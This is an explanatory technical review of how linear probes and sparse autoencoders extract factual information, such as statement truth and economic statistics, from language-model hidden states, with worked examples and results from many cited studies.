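# Probes and sparse autoencoders as tools for extracting factual information from the hidden states of language models

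## Hidden states and the facts that can be read from them

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers for each small piece of the text at each stage of processing. Researchers call each list a hidden state, or an activation. The contents of these lists result from training and are not designed by anyone, but fairly simple tools can recover factual information from them, such as whether a sentence is true or what a county's unemployment rate is. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) found that a simple linear model on hidden states estimated economic statistics more accurately than the text answers of the same language models.

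Researchers mostly use two tools to read facts from hidden states. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns, without labels, to split hidden states into many simpler features. Both need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use them on models with downloadable weights but not on models that a company offers only through a chat window.

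### From a sentence to a vector

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." as an example of the easiest task in a graded series of true-or-false tests. The paper's main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The model splits the sentence into roughly eight tokens, which are words or parts of words, counting the full stop. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers. The starting vector for "Paris" does not depend on the rest of the sentence.

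Next, 32 layers revise the vectors one after another. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector over "France" can pick up that the sentence is about Paris. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, compare it to a memory in which patterns in the vector call up stored content. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. For one token, the state after layer l is

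hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ is the contribution of attention and fₗ that of the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. Anything that an early layer has worked out and a later layer needs must therefore pass through it, which makes it the usual place to probe. Eight tokens and 32 layers give 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers for one short sentence.

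Of the 256 hidden states, Poulis and colleagues read the state over the full stop, because the full stop comes after everything else in the sentence. In models of this kind, the state over a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so the state over "Paris" cannot reflect the claim about France, which comes later.

The rule makes it possible for a model to summarise a statement at its full stop. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether the open model LLaMA-2-13B does this. The prompt ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and left the model to supply the verdict, TRUE or FALSE. In another run, Marks and Tegmark replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true, and saved the hidden states. They then pasted the saved states into the false run, one at a time, and recorded how far the verdict moved. Three groups of states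 affected the verdict: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the verdict had already formed. The second group is the most informative because a full stop has almost no content of its own, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the model stores the statement's truth there. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they saw this pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the full stop is a sensible place to look for a statement's truth, but the truth may not always be stored there.

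A fact follows a similar path through the model when the model has to supply it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), following earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues, describes three steps for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers add attributes of the person to the hidden states at the name's tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract "Honolulu" from it.

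### What it means for a fact to lie along a direction

A hidden state with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but a three-dimensional room can illustrate the idea. Each statement is a point in the room. Statements about cities are near the floor and statements about arithmetic are near the ceiling, while true statements are towards the window and false ones towards the door. An arrow from door to window is then a truth direction. To project a statement's point onto the arrow, one multiplies each entry of the state by the matching entry of the arrow and adds up the products. With only two entries, a state (3, 1) and an arrow (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Because height represents topic, topic affects the result if the arrow tilts upwards but not if it is level.

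The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store recognisable properties as vectors that add up to the hidden state. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept that the state encodes. The idea comes from older word vectors, where "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is close to "Paris". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why the hypothesis might hold. In its simplified mathematical model, the next-token objective and gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, together push the network towards representing concepts linearly.

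The linear representation hypothesis is loosely defined. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding features that are not directions does not show that no features are. Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for a particular model, location inside it, feature and dataset, then testing whether a linear map predicts the feature on that data within a stated error.

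The choice of what a probe looks for can decide whether it succeeds. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that looked for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes that looked for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99%. The type of fact also matters. In other experiments, the mapping from a country to its capital was linear, but the mapping from a company to its chief executive was not. Linear relations tended to appear where the two names often occur together in the training text. A method that reads common facts well may therefore do worse on rare ones, which are often the ones worth extracting.

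Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a linear tool can decode a feature from whether the model uses that feature to produce its output, two questions that papers tend to merge. A probe can test only whether the feature is decodable. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden states while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Decoding may be enough for someone who only wants to extract facts.

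### Four targets under one name

Papers about "truth" inside language models study several different things. The differences are clearest in the label, which is the answer the tool is supposed to predict.

The simplest target is the truth of a statement in the input. Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants from Geonames, a public database of place names, and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They drew the false countries in proportion to their frequency among the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" does not indicate whether a statement is true. The labels come from the database, so a statement is labeled "true" even for a model that never learned the fact. This makes it awkward to claim, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does, that a probe can detect whether the model *believes* a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language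 Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", and distinguishes the labels in a dataset from those in the model.

A second target is the correctness of the model's own answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer freely, and labelled each answer 1 if it matched the stored answer, "Hartford", and 0 if it did not. Because these labels depend on the model's answers as well as the answer key, they have to be made again for each model.

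Even then, it may be unclear what a probe has learned. Lu (2026) points out in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that models, when asked whether they believe an answer, usually endorse correct answers and reject wrong ones. But a model may, for example, calculate 14 × 14 as 197 and then endorse that result. When correctness and endorsement conflicted, directions that Lu had fitted to the contrast between right and wrong answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

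A third kind of fact is whether the model knows anything about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. This label, too, varies by model. It is also rough, as they acknowledge, because a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know the entity but miss the few attributes it was asked about.

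The last target is the value of an attribute, such as a date, a latitude or a population. Buckmann and colleagues work with county-level figures such as unemployment and firm-level figures such as total assets. The labels come from published statistics, so they do not depend on the model. The probe predicts a number instead of a class.

Correctness and knowledge are especially easy to confuse, because models' answers are mostly correct when they draw on knowledge from training. Cheang and colleagues give an example where the two differ. "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in a model's training data, and this association produces a correct sentence when the prompt asks where Obama studied but a false one when it asks where he was born. The model uses a learned association in both cases, and its hidden states are similar.

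### Learning with labels and without

To make a linear probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, save one hidden state per statement from a given layer, and fit one weight per entry of the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates the two classes. The weights form a vector of the same length as the hidden state, and Poulis and colleagues call this vector the truth direction at that layer. They used 1,116 training statements for their simplest city task. Because the training is supervised, the labels determine the direction, and the probe picks up whatever predicts them best, whether that is truth or something that merely accompanies truth in the examples.

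SAEs are based on the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its hidden states have entries by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. An SAE learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and an activation value for every token. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents. It is unsupervised, so it needs a large amount of text but no labels. Many users skip training and use ready-made suites such as Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

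Fitting an SAE doesn't require labels, but identifying what its latents represent does. In the entity study, Ferrando and colleagues had to count how often each latent was active on known and on unknown entities to find the latents whose activity differed between the two. Whether using an SAE also reduces the overall need for labels is an empirical question.

### Scoring a detector, and the data it was not fitted on

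Papers report most results for two-class labels as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means that the detector separates the classes well but gives the negative examples the higher scores.

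The measure needs no cut-off, so it slightly overstates how useful the detector is in practice. Anyone using the detector must still choose a score above which to trust a statement, and choosing it well also requires labelled examples.

A detector's average score can also hide poor performance on one type of error. Cheang and colleagues split a model's false answers into those that rest on a learned association, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, and those with no such basis. For LLaMA, existing detection methods reached an AUROC of about 0.86–0.93 on the baseless errors but only 0.48–0.69 on the associated ones. Baseless errors outnumbered associated ones by about five to one in the LLaMA-3-8B data. At that ratio, a detector that scores 0.90 on baseless errors and 0.60 on associated ones would still score 0.85 overall.

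A probe's measured accuracy also depends on where the test examples come from. In-domain data are labelled examples of the same kind as those on which the probe will be used. Out-of-domain data may differ from these in topic, grammar or format. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain statements to statements in a chat format. The AUC remained high, at 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. A change that looks just as small can make a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like the one about Paris and found near-perfect in-domain scores from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, while probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

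Without some labelled examples from the new domain, it is hard to know which of these two outcomes to expect, so the practical value of both tools depends on how many such examples they need. Buckmann and colleagues report that a few dozen were sufficient for their economic statistics, which would make it practical to label each new domain as it comes up. If the tools need thousands, each new domain requires thousands more, and labels that depend on the model's answers must also be collected again for each model. Anyone who can supply that many reliable labels already has much of the information the tool was supposed to extract.

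## How a linear probe is trained

Researchers train a linear probe after the language model is finished. They keep the model's weights fixed and fit only the probe's weights, usually a few thousand numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Probes for truth or knowledge are trained the same way, but with different labels.

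### From labelled text to a table of numbers

The standard method for training a linear probe needs text with a label for each example, though some methods only require a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. For their simplest task, Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and set aside 30% for testing. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden states for the remaining statements form a table with 1,116 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of ones and zeros for the labels.

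Collecting the hidden states takes little compute because the model only reads the text and doesn't generate any. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect whether a model knows the answer to a question. For a model with 12 billion parameters, they estimated that one reading pass over their bank of 791,060 facts takes less than an hour on a machine with eight H100 chips. Sampling eight answers to every question takes about 39 hours.

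Small mistakes at this stage can go unnoticed. For many models, the text should begin with a special token, which the software that formats a conversation often adds. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a second processing step added this token again, and a probe for conflicts between a prompt and the model's memory scored an AUROC of only 0.534 on Mistral-7B. Removing the duplicate changed the score and the chosen layer.

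Researchers then centre the states by subtracting the average training state μ from each one, h̃ = h − μ. They later subtract the same μ from the test states. If the classes are balanced, a score of zero marks the midpoint between them, so the probe needs no constant term. Some researchers also divide each entry by its standard deviation so that entries with large values do not dominate.

### Fitting the direction

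Most probes use logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h̃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w is the direction. Fitting means finding the w that minimises

L(w) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term is a penalty on long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength.

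The penalty matters because there are more weights than examples. With 4,096 weights and 1,116 statements, some w will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't show whether the probe will work on new statements. Without a penalty, the loss also keeps falling as w gets longer, so the fit never converges. Researchers choose λ by testing several values on validation data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried six values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴ and kept 10⁻⁴. Such values do not carry over between papers, because they depend on how each team scales its data and writes its loss.

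A simpler method needs no optimisation at all. The difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, takes the average true state minus the average false state:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and the data consist of affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The mean hidden state is (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −2) for false ones. The difference of means, (2, 4), gives the probe's weights. An average true statement then scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = +10 and an average false one scores −10, with the cut-off at zero.

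Individual statements scatter around these means, and the difference of means ignores how they scatter. Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, corrects for it:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies among statements with the same label and how much each pair of entries varies together. In the example, suppose the two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4. LDA then divides the first component of (2, 4) by 1 and the second by 4, which gives (2, 1). A true statement at (1, −1), whose second entry is unusually low, scores −2 on the difference of means and +1 on the LDA direction, so only LDA classifies it correctly. If the entries are normally distributed within each class, the difference of means classifies about 89% of statements correctly and LDA about 92%.

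The example contains no negated statements, so we can't tell from it whether the second entry tracks truth or something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. Probes trained on such data can fail on statements that contain "not".

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA if both classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. All three methods agree if the scatter is also equally wide in every direction. In real hidden states the scatter is far from equal, and the data are limited. The covariance matrix of a 4,096-entry state has about 8.4 million distinct values, too many to estimate well from a few thousand statements. Shrinkage LDA therefore pulls the estimated matrix towards a simple one with equal variances.

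In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how much the choice of method matters. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply factual and hallucinated responses, so the models did not write their own.

| Method | What researchers must estimate or tune | Mean AUROC in Lee, Seo and Lim |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | two averages | 0.834 |
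| Shrinkage LDA | two averages and a covariance matrix | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | one weight per entry | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with penalty | one weight per entry and λ | 0.952 |

The paper's title comes from a further result. When Lee, Seo and Lim removed the difference-of-means direction from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499, which is chance. This is weaker evidence about language models than it sounds, because removing that direction gives the two classes equal means. By a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote from earlier work, no linear predictor can then improve on a constant guess, so a linear probe would have failed on any data. The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative, since it shows that the scatter around the means matters a good deal in practice.

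The direction that classifies one dataset most accurately may work less well on other datasets or for steering the model. The LDA correction adjusts the direction for irrelevant variation in one dataset, and that variation may differ in another. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied it only when training and test statements came from the same dataset, and used the plain difference of means elsewhere. In their steering experiments, the difference-of-means direction shifted the model's true-or-false verdict more than the logistic regression direction did in seven of eight conditions, although the probes had classified the statements about equally well.

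### When the label is a number

For an attribute such as an unemployment rate or a latitude, the label is a number and the probe becomes a linear regression. The usual form is ridge regression, which predicts ŷ = w · h̃ + b and minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

With centred states, b is simply the average label. The best weights have an exact formula:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y

where H is the table of centred states, y the column of centred labels and I the identity matrix. The second version is quicker when there are fewer examples than entries. A case with one entry shows the effect of the penalty. If three counties have centred states −1, 0 and 1 and centred rates −2, 0 and 2, then w = 4 / (2 + λ). With no penalty, w is 2 and fits the data exactly. With λ = 2 it is 1, and every prediction moves halfway back to the average.

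Researchers often score such a probe with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared errors from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1. On new data R² can fall below zero, which means the average would have been a better guess. For attributes that span several orders of magnitude, such as population or total assets, predicting the logarithm usually makes sense, because otherwise a few very large values determine the fit.

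Ridge regression also works on yes-or-no labels coded as numbers, and Aijaz and colleagues used it this way to separate known from unknown facts. This gives the same direction as LDA with a constant added to every variance, so their probe is in effect a form of shrinkage LDA.

### Which token to read

Probes on single statements usually take the hidden state at the full stop as input. Marks and Tegmark also tried the last word, but the main variation in the states there sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" fell into one cluster, whether they were true or false. For questions, Aijaz and colleagues used the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

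Changing the prompt changes the hidden state at the last token. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before their statements and fitted new probes. For the simple factual tasks, the new probes' directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones. A probe is therefore specific to a prompt format as well as to a model and a layer.

When an answer is longer than one token, the probe can be trained on the hidden state at the last token, on the average of the states over all tokens of the answer, or on every token as a separate example with the label of the whole answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a well-known deception probe of the third kind, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on every token of a response except the last five.

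Per-token training on 1,000 statements of 20 tokens gives 20,000 rows but only 1,000 independent labels. Many of the rows are also useless. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" have identical hidden states up to the word "in", because a state cannot reflect later words, but those states have opposite labels. For the difference of means, such rows cancel out, and if all statements have the same length, per-token training gives the same direction as averaging each statement's hidden states. Neither result is guaranteed for logistic regression. A drawback of averaging is that a signal present only at the full stop of an eight-token statement shrinks to an eighth of its size.

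Ying and colleagues compared all three options on Llama-3.3-70B, using logistic regression, difference of means and LDA. Logistic regression on averaged tokens performed best. However, they scored every probe on averaged test states, which may favour probes trained on averaged states. They also judged probes by how well they carried over between several kinds of truth, so a team that needs only one narrow domain might get a different result.

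### Which layer to read

The best layer differs between models but tends to be in the middle or somewhat later. Lee, Seo and Lim found it at layer 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. In the three models that Aijaz and colleagues probed, the best layers were 16 of 32, 33 of 48 and 39 of 60.

The standard method is to fit a probe at every layer and compare the probes on validation data. This data must be separate from the final test data, because otherwise the reported score is the highest of 32 or more attempts and partly reflects luck. An accuracy of 90% on 478 statements has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers are mostly noise. When labels are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation instead of setting aside a fixed validation set. For example, they split the training data into five parts, fit the probe on four,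 score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring.

The choice of layer makes only a modest difference when the test data resemble the training data. In experiments by Lee, Seo and Lim, probing the middle layer gave an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer chosen in hindsight. Averaging the predictions from the five layers with the best cross-validation scores gave 0.954. Scoring every layer took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples.

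The choice of layer matters far more if the probe has to work on kinds of text it was not trained on. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes failed on negated sentences, which validation on affirmative sentences alone could not have revealed. The validation set for choosing a layer should therefore include at least some of the kinds of text the probe will be used on. Ying and colleagues chose their layer by performance across domains, but some of the transfer scores they report come from the same datasets and are probably slightly too high.

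### What a high score leaves open

Belinkov points out that a probe's accuracy, say 87.8%, means little without a comparison. The weakest baseline is always guessing the more common label. A stronger one is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Several studies have found that probes can recover a surprising amount even from random features, because those features still carry information about which words are in the text.

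A quick way to check the procedure is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Aijaz and colleagues did this and got an AUROC of about 0.5 on held-out facts, as expected by chance. A higher value would point to a fault, such as using the test data to choose the layer. Shuffling cannot show whether the original probe relied on a misleading cue, though. If true statements happened to be longer than false ones, for example, shuffling would also break the link between length and label.

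In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity to memorise. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

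A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels, and this result is one of the main arguments for keeping probes linear. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

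*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same label in a control task. The same research group argued that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains, and that limiting the probe's power therefore makes little sense. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy, so a property that a probe can learn from few examples has a short code.

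For someone who wants to extract facts, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe is responsible for the answers, as long as they are also correct for new facts. But a probe that has memorised which label goes with each city gives no information about a city it has never seen, so a control is useful to the extent that it predicts this failure.

Control tasks were designed for single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A recent adaptation groups examples by another feature the probe might exploit, instead of by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would help when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.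 One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The main probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For statements about cities, the equivalent of the first control would be to give each country a random label.

Another common check is to fit the probe on layer 0, before the model has done any processing. If the probe works there, the words alone are enough to predict the label. Aijaz and colleagues report a score of about 0.5 at layer 0, but this is close to guaranteed at the last prompt token, because that token is part of the chat format and is the same for every question. Its layer-0 vector does not depend on the words before it. The same is true of a full stop. A real test for word cues has to include the content words, for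 example by averaging the layer-0 states of the whole sentence.

A more direct check is to predict the label from the suspected cue alone. Aijaz and colleagues found that question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58 and subject popularity at most 0.60, while probes on hidden states reached 0.89 to 0.95. When they matched known and unknown questions by length, the score of the probe on the largest model fell from 0.890 to 0.831. Most of the signal remained, but length may have contributed to the original score. In the three datasets of Lee, Seo and Lim, length alone gave between 0.511 and 0.610.

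The split between training and test data can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a dataset of pairs of nearly identical items with opposite labels. A random split separates many of these pairs, so the probe is tested on items whose near-copies had the opposite label in training. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split, far below chance, but rose to 0.56 when both items in a pair were kept in the same set. Near-copies with the same label, such as paraphrases of one fact, inflate accuracy instead.

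The remedy is to split the data by fact or by topic instead of by row. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps both members of each pair on the same side of the split and never puts the same sentence context on both sides. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) goes further and holds out whole topics, with 5,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and another 5,000 for testing.

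Even if a probe passes every check, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the hidden states.

### What the labelled examples must contain

Balancing true and false statements in the training set is the easiest requirement to meet. If 90% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 90% accurate. However, training on a balanced set produces probabilities suited to data in which half the statements are true. If 90% of new statements are true, the log-odds w · h̃ need a constant shift of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This shift doesn't change the ranking of statements, so the AUROC stays the same.

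Compound statements take more care. Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city statements with "and", making each half true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%) so that the whole was true half the time. This balances the labels, but a probe that uses only the first half would still be right about 79% of the time, so a probe's accuracy should be compared with 79% rather than 50%.

The items must also have clear answers, or the probe will learn from noise. Marks and Tegmark excluded cities that share a name with another city, and one of them went through the Spanish vocabulary by hand to delete words with several good translations. Aijaz and colleagues compared facts that a model answered correctly at least six times out of eight with facts that it never got right. They left out the facts in between, whose labels were less reliable. When they repeated the sampling, only 60% of these labels came out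 the same, compared with 99% of the "unknown" labels. But in practice a probe will also be used on the in-between facts, and a score measured on the two extremes does not apply to them.

The hardest requirement is that the training statements' other properties vary independently of truth. In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, and in their Spanish vocabulary statements at 0.95. A probe trained on these alone could succeed by detecting probable text. Negating the statements reverses the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89, so mixing affirmative and negated statements weakens the link between probability and truth. Ying and colleagues made statements false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a quantity or swapping in a wrong name, so that no single pattern would mark the false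 ones.

Nobody can list every such cue in advance, and those missed can account for much of a probe's score. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict the proficiency of language learners from their writing. On texts from the collections used in training, agreement with the human grades averaged 0.587, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new collections it fell to 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned the language and topic of the texts, which correlated with the grades in the training data.

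## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and searched for factual features

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels and produces tens of thousands of directions, whereas a linear probe is a single direction fitted to labels that researchers supply. Researchers then use labels to search the SAE's directions for one that tracks the fact they want.

### Superposition

A hidden state of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 entries, so at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to one another. A language model probably keeps track of many more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis allows for this, because overlapping directions do little harm as long as only a few properties apply to any one token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

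h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of entries in h, and nearly all of the a's are zero for a given token.

A hidden state with two entries and three features shows why it matters that most features are inactive. Suppose the features point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 2, the hidden state is (2, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active with strength 2, the projections are 1, 1 and −2, so the same method identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), so no tool could recover which features were active.

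### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state into a list of latent activations, and the decoder turns the list back into a hidden state:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

For Gemma-2-2B, h has 2,304 entries and z may have 73,728. Each latent has its own encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and its own decoder direction, which is what it adds to the rebuilt state ĥ. The function f sets most latents to zero. In its classic form, training minimises

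‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, and λ determines how much accuracy the SAE gives up to keep that sum small.

This penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. Suppose a state extends 3 units along one latent's direction, and no other latent is involved. The loss is then (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the latent takes the value 2.5 instead of 3. Many newer SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead, written ‖z‖₀. In the same example, the loss is then 1 at z = 3 and 9 at z = 0, so the latent keeps its full value. But the number of active latents changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's ready-made suite of SAEs, uses an approximate gradient called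 a straight-through estimator.

The main designs differ in the function f. Suppose four latents have the values 0.2, 1.5, −0.7 and 3.0 before f is applied:

| Function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | set negative values to zero | 0.2, 1.5, 0, 3.0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | keep only the k largest values | 0, 0, 0, 3.0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1 | keep values above a threshold learned for each latent | 0, 1.5, 0, 3.0 |

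TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or the last word of a complicated claim. JumpReLU lets the number vary, which is one reason Gemma Scope uses it. The BatchTopK variant picks the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number per token is fixed only on average.

### Size, cost and what gets lost

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 for each entry of the hidden state. They set the average number of active latents between 80 and 320. Each SAE had about 340 million weights and took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens of web text, using a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. At that rate, training an SAE for each of the model's 26 layers would take a little over 300 hours on the same chip, which a university group could afford.

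Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on much more text. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), it used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with about a million. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on only 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. None of this text had to be labeled, but the choice of text matters because an SAE can't form a latent for something that never comes up in its training data. A team interested in a narrow field may therefore need to collect a large amount of text from it.

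An SAE also leaves out part of each hidden state. The fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison reached an explained variance (defined the same way as R²) of about 0.85. The remaining 15% does not show up in any latent, although a linear probe on the original hidden state can still use it. To test how much this missing information matters to the language model, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the hidden state at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. In Llama-3-8B, replacing a late layer did less damage than replacing an early or middle one, partly because the reconstructions were better there and partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the error. This is a slight drawback for extracting facts, because the best layers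 for reading them tend to be in the middle. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

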